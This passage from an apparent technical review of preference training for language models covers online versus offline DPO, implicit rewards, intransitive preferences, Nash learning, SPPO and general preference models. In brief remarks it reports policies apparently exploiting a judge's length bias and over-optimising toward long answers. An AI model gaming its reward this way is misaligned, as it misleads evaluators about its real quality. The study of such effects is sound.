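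One explanation is coverage, since an online policy produces many new responses as it changes and so may train on more varied data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling the pairs removed most of the benefit, although the responses and labels were the same. Light shuffling did no harm. So with IPO, it seems to matter that a response is one the policy might write at that point in training. On Chatbot Arena, though, training on the shuffled data came close to online training.

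High-quality responses did not make up for training offline. Tang and colleagues built a dataset from the responses of fully trained online policies, which were much better than those of the starting policy, but offline training on it improved the starting policy only slightly. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from a policy close to the starting one. This fits Xu's safety results, where DPO improved once the starting model resembled the data.

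A separate preference model had labelled the shuffled data, so an explicit reward was not enough by itself. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the opposite comparison, always using fresh responses and changing only the type of reward. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. In one version, a separate reward model trained on the same data labelled the pairs, and in the other, the DPO policy's implicit reward was used to label them.

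| Labels | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Iterative DPO with implicit labels raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 1 point, though some of that gain may have come from the new prompts or the extra training. Using a separate reward model added another 2.7 points. These results cover one small model on one benchmark, but together with the shuffling test they suggest that fresh responses and explicit rewards each help.

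### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

An implicit reward can be less accurate than an explicit one at identifying the preferred response, even when both are trained on the same comparisons. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported early results suggesting that DPO policies generalise to new kinds of data about as well as PPO policies, but they left the question open.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards on three preference datasets, using two Gemma models and Mistral 7B, and measured how often each reward favoured the chosen response. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments, which is about what chance would produce. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The explicit reward was also more accurate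 when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the responses changed. Iterative DPO involves both changes, since it usually adds new prompts and the policy's responses keep shifting.

The difference is surprising because both kinds of reward can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss. They differ only in the last step, where an explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response (a long list of numbers), while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the individual tokens.

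Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that this makes implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Suppose training raises the reward of "The meeting is at noon". An explicit reward model is likely to represent "It starts at 12 pm" similarly, so that sentence's reward tends to rise too. The second sentence's implicit reward rises only if the policy gives its exact tokens a higher probability, and training on the first sentence may leave that probability unchanged or even lower it. The researchers prove that in some simple settings an implicit reward model learns nothing useful about tokens missing from the training data, while an explicit one generalises correctly if its representations are good enough.

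They also trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit rewards were usually more accurate when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. But implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. This partly conflicts with Lin's finding that explicit rewards generalise better to almost every other dataset. Lin's datasets contained chat, web-based answers and summaries, so both results could be right if implicit rewards lose accuracy mainly when wording and style change.

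More accurate rewards do not always produce better policies. Among the offline policies that Tang and colleagues trained, accuracy on the preference data had little relation to win rate. Their online policies wrote better responses, even though they identified the preferred response in less than half of that dataset's pairs. Making DPO's implicit reward fit the dataset better is therefore unlikely to close the gap in response quality.

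### Whether a judge is easier to learn than a policy

It is odd that online training helps when nobody adds new human judgements. The reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Generating new responses adds none either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that online and offline training have the same solution if the policy and reward model can represent the same rewards and both training procedures find the exact optimum.

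Their experiments nevertheless found a clear gap between online and offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model selected the best and worst. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy and used the same human comparisons. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online training when both methods ran for the same number of steps. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

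Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the data by adding more prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the explanation that extra samples made optimisation easier. They accept that DPO's weaker control over responses outside the dataset, which Yuda Song and others had stressed, contributes to the gap. They doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and SimPO performs well without one.

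They favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires the right choice at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will tend to find a simple reward that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the same comparisons but correspond to needlessly complicated rewards. Shi and colleagues similarly found that a reward with few relevant features takes less data to learn than the policy does.

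Some evidence suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a very capable model. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. Mathematics may be different, since Ivison and colleagues saw a clear gain on GSM8K from a larger reward model.

Razin and colleagues dispute a related claim, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They show that an implicit reward can score right answers above wrong ones by more than a given margin δ without making right answers more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy gives a right answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may do so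 only once in 45 million, even though its implicit reward ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the DPO loss could not generate any correct routes, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

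This leaves open whether online training needs less data because good rewards are simple, but it weakens one argument for that view. Swamy and colleagues found that implicit rewards predicted held-out comparisons less well than explicit ones, and attributed this to the policy being more complicated to learn than a reward. Razin's explanation, that implicit rewards follow exact wording too closely, accounts for the same finding without that assumption. Lin and colleagues had found no such difference on familiar data, so the finding may depend on the models and the task.

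### Where direct methods match or win

Direct methods do best when the responses in the fixed dataset resemble the policy's own outputs. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues built the whole dataset from the supervised policy's summaries and used GPT-4o to choose the preferred ones. Offline DPO then did about as well as online DPO that started from the same supervised policy. This is close to the setting for which Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO. A further round of online training after offline DPO still helped, presumably because the policy had moved away from the responses in the dataset.

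The results also depend on the task. Ivison and colleagues found DPO more truthful on four of five datasets and PPO more truthful on the fifth, UltraFeedback, where both methods had their best overall results. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO averaged 57.8 and PPO 57.9. In Xu's tests with the original Llama 7B, iterative DPO produced safe responses 100% of the time and PPO 98.6%, though PPO's responses were again more helpful. On Chatbot Arena data, Tang and colleagues found that offline supervised training on the winning responses did about as well as the online version.

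The strongest practical argument for offline DPO is its lower cost. Generating responses took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison's PPO runs. However, Ivison and colleagues did not compare how much compute the two methods used, and Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence rather than equal compute. A developer with a fixed budget could spend the money saved by using offline DPO on better preference data, which raised scores more than PPO did in Ivison's tests.

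It is less clear how much of the gap remains in very large models. Tang and colleagues trained policies with up to 11 billion parameters and found that the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed slowly as the policies grew. Policies trained on shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three datasets. Larger models may therefore depend less on when they see each response, but the responses still have to come from a policy that improves during training.

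## Preferences that no single score can represent

Explicit and implicit rewards generalise differently, but both give each response a single score. Such scores can't represent intransitive preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles can arise in one person's choices or in the pooled choices of several people.

### How a cycle can arise

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky found cycles in people's choices between gambles. His five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding 1 in 24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so the chances of neighbouring gambles looked almost equal, and people tended to pick the larger prize. But the difference in chances was obvious between the first and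 last gambles, and many of the same people then picked the better chance.

People can produce such a cycle by reasonably ignoring differences too small to matter. Suppose an annotator compares a series of chatbot answers, each slightly more readable and slightly less accurate than the one before. She might pick the more readable answer in each neighbouring pair, but still prefer the most accurate answer to the most readable one. Tversky chose participants who had already shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so his results show that it can happen, but not how common it is.

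A group can produce a cycle even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators compare responses A, B and C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, so the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

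### What a score does with a cycle

To order all three pairs correctly, a score would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third, so any score orders at most two of the three pairs correctly. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C order A against B and B against C correctly, but not C against A.

Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same score if the cycle is evenly balanced, meaning that each pair is compared equally often and the more popular response in each pair wins the same share p of comparisons. Each response then wins a share p against one rival and 1 − p against the other, so it wins half its comparisons overall. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's score is its actual number of wins minus the number the model predicts. With equal scores, the model predicts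 that every response wins half the time, so all the slopes are zero. The log-likelihood has only one peak, apart from adding a constant to every score, so equal scores are the best fit. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If the same policy generates both responses in every pair, the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate, but its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

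The fitted model's average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing, even if 90% of people agree on every pair. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would get two pairs right but have a higher loss, 0.92, because they give a high probability to the wrong answer on the third. A model that gave each pair its own probability could reduce the loss to 0.64 with two-thirds majorities and 0.33 with 90% majorities.

Real cycles are unlikely to be perfectly balanced, and small imbalances can have large effects. Suppose 35% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, while 32.5% rank them B, C, A and 32.5% rank them C, A, B. A's Bradley-Terry score is then about 0.03 above B's, and C's is about 0.03 below. Suppose also that the reference policy makes all three equally likely and β is 0.02, as for InstructGPT. The best RLHF policy then gives A 82% of the time, B 15% and C 3%, although 65% of annotators prefer C to A. If the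 first group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each, C's share rises to 96% and A's falls to 0.1%.

Other scoring rules can't avoid the problem. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without exact ties, a reward that is always higher for the response the majority prefers exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds whether or not the reward fits Bradley-Terry. The absence of cycles is enough because a path that keeps moving from one response to another that beats it can then never return to an earlier response, so it must end at one that nothing beats. That response gets the highest reward, and repeating the process on the remaining responses ranks them too. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is sufficient.

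### Reading both responses together

A pair preference model takes the prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. Because each pair gets its own probability, the model can represent cycles. Munos and colleagues built one by giving a language model a text and two summaries, prompting it to output 1 or 2, and training it further on human choices. PairRM, a public model with only 0.4 billion parameters, outputs the log-odds that the first response wins. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C must add up to the log-odds of A beating C, but PairRM's need not.

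A pair preference model also depends less on which responses the developer collects. With unlimited data, it learns the same probability that A is preferred to B whatever other responses are in the dataset, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can shift with those responses. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers could keep one preference model over several rounds of training and add new comparisons.

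The first drawback of pairwise comparison is the computation it requires. A reward model scores each of K responses once, whereas comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for 5 responses, 120 for 16 and 4,950 for 100.

Pair preference models are also sensitive to the order of the responses. Swapping two responses should turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, but often doesn't. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the network's representation of the second response can depend on the first, but not the other way round. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the outputs highly asymmetric. Developers can run both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of comparisons. If response A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.55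 when it comes second, the average is 0.625.

When preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, so even a perfect model of pairwise preferences does not determine which response to train towards. IPO goes back to a single score for each response, its average win rate against a fixed set of alternatives.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues instead treat training as a game between two policies. Both respond to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The aim is to find

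max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This policy forms a Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself, so neither player could do better by changing its policy alone. A policy wins exactly half the time against its copy, so no other policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such an equilibrium exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and others with pursuing this goal in a paper that came before *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

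Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest example. Let a policy play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and count a draw as half a win. Then:

- always playing paper beats it with probability r + p/2
- always playing scissors beats it with probability p + s/2
- always playing rock beats it with probability s + r/2

These three probabilities add up to 1.5, so their average is 0.5. If one is below 0.5, another must be above it. The policy is therefore unbeatable only if all three equal 0.5, which happens only when r, p and s are each one third. If a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, it loses to paper 62.5% of the time.

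The equilibrium also responds less abruptly to changes in who annotates. In the uneven example above, without a KL penalty, it gives A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%. After the first group shrinks to 30%, the shares become 30%, 40% and 30%. A chatbot that mixed its responses this way would give different responses to different users who send the same request.

If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, this is the only case in which the policy always gives the same response. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the policy always gives the fourth.

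Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences, but it does so only when no response beats all the others. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer A, but Bradley-Terry training favours B. The Nash policy always gives A, which the other 40% rank last. The choice between the two methods is therefore partly between the Borda count and majority rule.

A policy that simply trains against itself may never settle. If it plays too much rock, training favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy instead. Each round has two steps, where ∝ means "proportional to":

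blend(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ blend(y) · exp(η · P(y beats blend))

η is the step size and τ is the weight of a KL penalty. If the policy can store a separate probability for every response, the latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, so there is no need to keep copies of old policies. A language model can't store a separate probability for every response, so Munos and colleagues used an approximate version based on ordinary reinforcement learning.

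Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash-MD policy gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the blend. It beat the ordinary RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons and a policy trained only against itself in 59%. A policy trained to beat only the supervised model won 15% of comparisons with RLHF. It also beat the supervised model less often than any other trained policy, so poor optimisation probably explains some of its weakness. Munos and colleagues warn that RLHF and Nash learning used different preference models and that the experiment does not show which is better.

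### SPO, DNO and SPPO

Three methods published in 2024 look for the same equilibrium by self-play, in which a policy competes against its own responses.

Swamy and others introduced SPO (self-play preference optimisation) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and tested it on simulated robots and games. In one test, they pooled the preferences of three groups of simulated annotators. Each group's preferences were consistent, but the pooled preferences formed a cycle. In tests where the annotators preferred whichever behaviour had the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat a method that repeatedly retrained a reward model. It also matched that method on some tasks when labels were flipped at random, although SPO has no reward model to average out the noise.

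Corby Rosset and others designed direct Nash optimisation (DNO) for language models. In theory, it fits differences between win rates and cancels the normaliser Z(x) as DPO does. According to *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a competing method, the practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss in rounds, adds responses written by GPT-4 to the training data, and has GPT-4 score each response numerically. If so, the training pairs for a given prompt can't contain a cycle, because numerical scores always have an order.

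Wu and colleagues named their own method SPPO, which also stands for self-play preference optimisation. In round t, the ideal update is

π_next(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

This is the best RLHF policy with the win rate as the reward, the previous policy as the reference and 1/η in place of β. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. With η at 1, the update changes rock to 49.8%, paper to 28.2% and scissors to 22.0%. Paper gains because it beats the current policy most often. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over many rounds approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep circling it. Their experiments use the latest policy after three rounds, which the proof does not cover.

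To train a language model, they take logarithms and replace the normaliser's logarithm with η/2. The loss for a response y is

( log[π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] − η · (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2) )²

A response that wins half the time has a target log-ratio of zero, so its probability should stay the same. One that wins 70% of the time has a target of 0.2η. For a single pair with a definite winner, this loss equals the two terms that Cal-DPO adds, so it also penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

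In each round, the current policy wrote five responses to each prompt, PairRM compared them, and Wu and colleagues trained on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. They started from a released Mistral 7B model with a length-controlled win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
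| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

SPPO also raised Llama 3 8B from 22.9% to 38.8%. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the Mistral model's score fell in the first two rounds and ended at 7.59 out of 10, barely above its starting score of 7.51.

The table probably overstates SPPO's lead over DPO. A public model from the company Snorkel, trained with three rounds of DPO on the same prompts and PairRM labels, scored 26.4%. In tests by Meng and colleagues, SimPO raised a released Mistral model from the same starting score to 32.1%, although SimPO's loss assumes a single score for each response.

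It is also doubtful that SPPO's gains come from handling cycles. Estimating win rates from only two of the five responses gave nearly the same result, 28.3%. And when the judge was PairRM, the preference model SPPO optimises for, the IPO policy beat the SPPO policy in the third round. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses.

*S-SPPO* (2026) criticises SPPO for treating PairRM's margins as accurate, and adjusts them according to how similar the two responses are in meaning. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four more recent methods based on games: INPO, EGPO, ONPO and MNPO.

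### Real cycles and noisy labels

This extra work is worthwhile only if cycles are common and reflect real preferences. Both are hard to judge from ordinary preference datasets, because most responses appear in only one pair, and finding a cycle requires comparisons among at least three responses.

Noise alone also produces many apparent cycles. If three responses are equally popular and each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the labels form a cycle 13% of the time. Finding cycles in single labels therefore does not show that Bradley-Terry is wrong.

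The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley-Terry, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as likely as its reverse. With the two-thirds majorities of the Condorcet example and independent labels, one direction would appear 30% of the time and the other 4%. Testing for this difference requires many labels on each of the three pairs formed from the same three responses.

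The estimates by Liu and colleagues come from theory, not annotation data. They randomly drew the shares of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations had a cycle. Real annotators are unlikely to be spread across the rankings in this way. Liu and colleagues also prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, partly because the number of triples grows quickly. Three annotators with random rankings produce a cycle in 5.6% of triples, so ten responses, which contain 120 triples, would have about seven cycles on average.

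The proof is weaker evidence against reward models than it seems. It assumes that annotators draw their rankings from a Luce model, which builds rankings the same way as the Plackett-Luce model described earlier. In that model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly. If the strengths differ, the population's majority preferences contain no cycles. The cycles in the proof appear only because a small panel's majority can differ from the population's, so collecting more labels per pair would gradually remove them.

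Some evidence of real cycles comes from a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, cited by Liu and colleagues, but it concerned voters rather than annotators. For language models, the most relevant measurement comes from Munos and colleagues, who trained a pair preference model and a reward model of the same size on human choices between summaries. On held-out choices, the pair preference model was about 78% accurate and the reward model about 76%. Cycles could explain some of this small gap, but so could the advantage of processing both summaries together. In the earlier typo example, a pair preference model could detect that the typo is the only difference.

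Win rates between policies can form a cycle even when everyone ranks the responses the same way. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine responses, numbered from worst to best. One policy picks at random from responses 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This kind of cycle is not a problem for a reward model, which can give response 9 the highest score. A policy that always gives response 9 beats all three.

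## Preference embeddings

A pair preference model can represent cycles, but it has to read every pair of responses together, and its output depends on which response comes first. A preference embedding model reads each response separately, as a reward model does, and gives it a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into the probability that people prefer one response to the other.

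### Skew-symmetric utility, blades and discs

The formula comes from decision theory. In the early 1980s, Peter Fishburn looked for a way to describe people whose choices between gambles form cycles, as Tversky had observed. Standard theory gives each gamble a utility u, and a person prefers p to q if u(p) − u(q) is positive. Fishburn replaced this difference with a function φ(p, q) that has two properties:

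- φ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the gambles only changes the sign: φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q)
- φ is bilinear, so its value for a random mixture of gambles is the average of its values for the gambles in the mixture

A difference of expected utilities has both properties, so the standard theory is a special case. But φ can also be positive for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. Germain Kreweras had proposed the same kind of function earlier. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) traces the preference embeddings now used for language models back to Fishburn's work.

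In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims used a function of this type to predict who wins a match. Their blade-chest model gives each player two vectors, a blade b for attack and a chest c for defence:

score of i against j = b_i · c_j − b_j · c_i

How well a blade works depends on the opponent's chest, so a player can do well against one opponent and badly against another who is just as strong overall. David Balduzzi and others studied the simplest version in 2019, in work on game-playing programs. In their disc game, a player's blade and chest are one number each, so every player can be placed at a point in a disc. Each player beats those up to half a turn ahead and loses to those up to half a turn behind, which makes the game a continuous version of rock, paper, scissors.

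### The general preference model

Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to language models in their general preference model (GPM). A language model reads the prompt and one response, and a new final layer outputs a vector v of 2k numbers, rescaled to length one. The numbers form k pairs (b, c), so each response has a point in each of k planes. The experiments used one to four planes.

To compare responses i and j, an operator R rotates each of i's points by 90 degrees, turning (b, c) into (−c, b). The score is the inner product of the rotated vector with j's vector:

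s(i beats j) = ⟨R v_i, v_j⟩ = Σ (b_i · c_j − c_i · b_j), summed over the k planes

Each plane is therefore a disc game, with b as the blade and c as the chest. People prefer i with probability σ(s), so the score s is the log-odds that they prefer i.

Another small layer reads only the prompt and outputs a non-negative scale λ for each plane. The model multiplies each plane's term by its λ, so a plane can matter more for some prompts than for others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness or style. However, the training data contain only choices between two responses, so a plane need not match any quality that people would recognise.

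Swapping two responses changes only the sign of the score, so their order cannot bias the result, and a response compared with itself has exactly a 50% chance of being preferred. The model also takes little compute to run, because the network processes each response only once. Comparing the vectors for every pair adds hardly any time.

Bradley-Terry is the case in which every response has the same chest. If each response's vector is [r, c], with its reward r and a constant c, the score is

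r_i · c − c · r_j = c · (r_i − r_j)

and setting c to 1 gives the usual formula. These vectors do not have a length of one, so a GPM with a single plane can only approximate Bradley-Terry. It can do this by placing responses on a short arc of the circle. For points at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, neighbours have a score of 0.174 and the outer two 0.342, almost exactly twice as much. A second plane makes an exact fit possible when rewards are bounded. The model can add the point (√(1 − r² − c²), 0), which brings the length to one and contributes nothing to any score.

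### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose a GPM has one plane with a scale of 1 and places three responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

| Response | Angle | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| B | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The score of A against B is 1 · 0.87 − 0 · (−0.5), or 0.87. B has the same score against C, and C against A, so each beats the next with probability 0.70. Scaling up the scores makes the preferences stronger. During training, Zhang and colleagues divide every score by 0.1, which would make the same wins almost certain. Umer and colleagues write the formula with the opposite sign, which only reverses the cycle.

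No fourth response in this plane can beat all three. The vectors of A, B and C add up to zero, so any other vector's scores against them add up to zero and cannot all be positive. For example, a response at 330 degrees beats A and B 62% of the time each but loses to C 73% of the time. This is a serious restriction, because a good answer may well be better than three flawed ones that beat each other in a cycle.

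A second plane removes the restriction. As Huang and colleagues show, the model can put A, B and C at the same point (1, 0) in the second plane, which leaves their scores against each other unchanged. Placing the good answer at (0, 0) in the first plane and (0, −1) in the second gives it a score of 1 against each of the others. Rescaling the vectors to length one changes the sizes of the scores but not their signs.

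Vectors can also represent some preferences that have no cycles but that Bradley-Terry cannot fit. In the earlier typo example, people choose A over a copy with a typo 95% of the time, A and an unrelated response B are equally popular, and people choose B over the copy 55% of the time. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0.07, 0) for B and (0, 2.94) for the copy fit these figures before any rescaling.

Zhang and colleagues prove that enough planes can represent any pattern of preferences. For an even number of responses k, vectors of k numbers are sufficient. One of their constructions gives every response its own coordinate and stores half its scores against the others in the remaining coordinates. This writes out the whole table of preferences, so the theorem does not establish how well a network will predict preferences it has not seen. Vectors of eight numbers still limit which preferences can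 be represented when a prompt has thousands of possible responses.

### Testing GPM against a reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained GPMs and Bradley-Terry reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and compared them on RewardBench. GPMs scored 7.44 points higher with Gemma 2B as the base model and 1.34 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B. The GPM scores are the best of four vector sizes for each base model, which favours GPMs slightly.

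Most of the larger gain seems to come from a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model using code based on the original GPM implementation:

| Starting model | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
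| Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

With Gemma, the retrained GPM came close to its original score, but the retrained reward model scored about five points higher than before. The comparison is not exact, because Huang and colleagues tried vectors of two and four numbers, while six had worked best for Gemma in the original experiments.

Cycles cannot explain the gain, whatever its true size, because every RewardBench comparison has a right answer and a single score could in principle get all of them right. Vectors may instead make the choices easier for a network to fit. The improvement came mainly from the two chat sections. GPM was slightly worse than the reward model on safety with both starting models, and on reasoning with Llama.

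To test cycles directly, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four datasets, while the reward models got between 50% and 63% right. The best of these is close to the two-thirds limit for a single score.

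This confirms that GPM can fit a cycle, but the test was easy. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 items, the model trained on them 50 times, and the test used different pairs from the same data. The result also does not show that people have cyclic preferences. An annotator who judged every pair by honesty alone, or who always gave honesty and helpfulness fixed weights, would not produce the cycle in the example.

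### Training a policy with GPM

A GPM only judges responses, so developers still need a method for training the policy. Zhang and colleagues propose general preference optimisation (GPO), which works in rounds like SPPO. In each round, the current policy π_t writes several responses to a prompt, and the new policy π minimises

( log[π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] − s̄(y) / β )²

where s̄(y) is the average score of y against the responses from π_t. SPPO uses the average win probability instead. A response with a positive average score becomes more probable, and one with a negative average score becomes less probable.

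Because the score is bilinear, a response's average score against the policy's responses equals its score against their average vector. GPM therefore acts like an ordinary reward model as long as the opponent stays fixed. If the policy gives A from the cycle half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, the average vector is (0.25, 0), and the average scores are 0 for A, −0.22 for B and 0.22 for C. Training favours C because it beats A, the most common response. As C becomes more common, the average vector turns, and the score of B rises because B beats C. When all three are equally common, the average vector is zero, so every response has an average score of zero.

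With Bradley-Terry vectors, s̄(y) is the reward of y minus the average reward, and each round is ordinary RLHF with the previous policy as the reference.

Using log-odds instead of win rates also changes the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium strategy plays C 67% of the time under win rates and 73% under log-odds, because log-odds give more weight to A's large advantage over B. The objection to log-odds in the IPO paper was that they have no upper limit. GPM bounds every score by using unit-length vectors and finite scales.

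Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with each method. They tried preference models of two sizes and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the results after the third round.

| Preference model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | SPPO | 40.0% | 42.1% | 2,136 |
| GPM, 2B | SPPO | 36.1% | 45.6% | 2,498 |
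| Bradley-Terry, 2B | GPO | 42.2% | 44.2% | 2,151 |
| GPM, 2B | GPO | 37.7% | 48.3% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | SPPO | 42.6% | 40.9% | 1,948 |
| GPM, 8B | SPPO | 39.5% | 41.6% | 2,385 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | GPO | 40.4% | 38.6% | 1,969 |
| GPM, 8B | GPO | 39.0% | 41.5% | 3,249 |

In all four comparisons, GPM produced longer answers, with a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers. This is possible, but the last row looks more like over-optimisation, because its answers were 66% longer than the starting model's and the policy's MT-Bench score had fallen from 8.03 to 7.54.

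Correcting for length during training did not give GPM a clear lead either. After one round of length-normalised GPO, the length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, was 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry.

Huang and colleagues got a slightly better result for GPM when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with SPPO. After three rounds, GPM led on length-controlled win rate by 0.2 points with the smaller preference models and 0.6 with the larger ones. Together, the two studies don't establish that replacing a Bradley-Terry reward model with GPM produces a better policy.

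### Separating the ranking from the cycles

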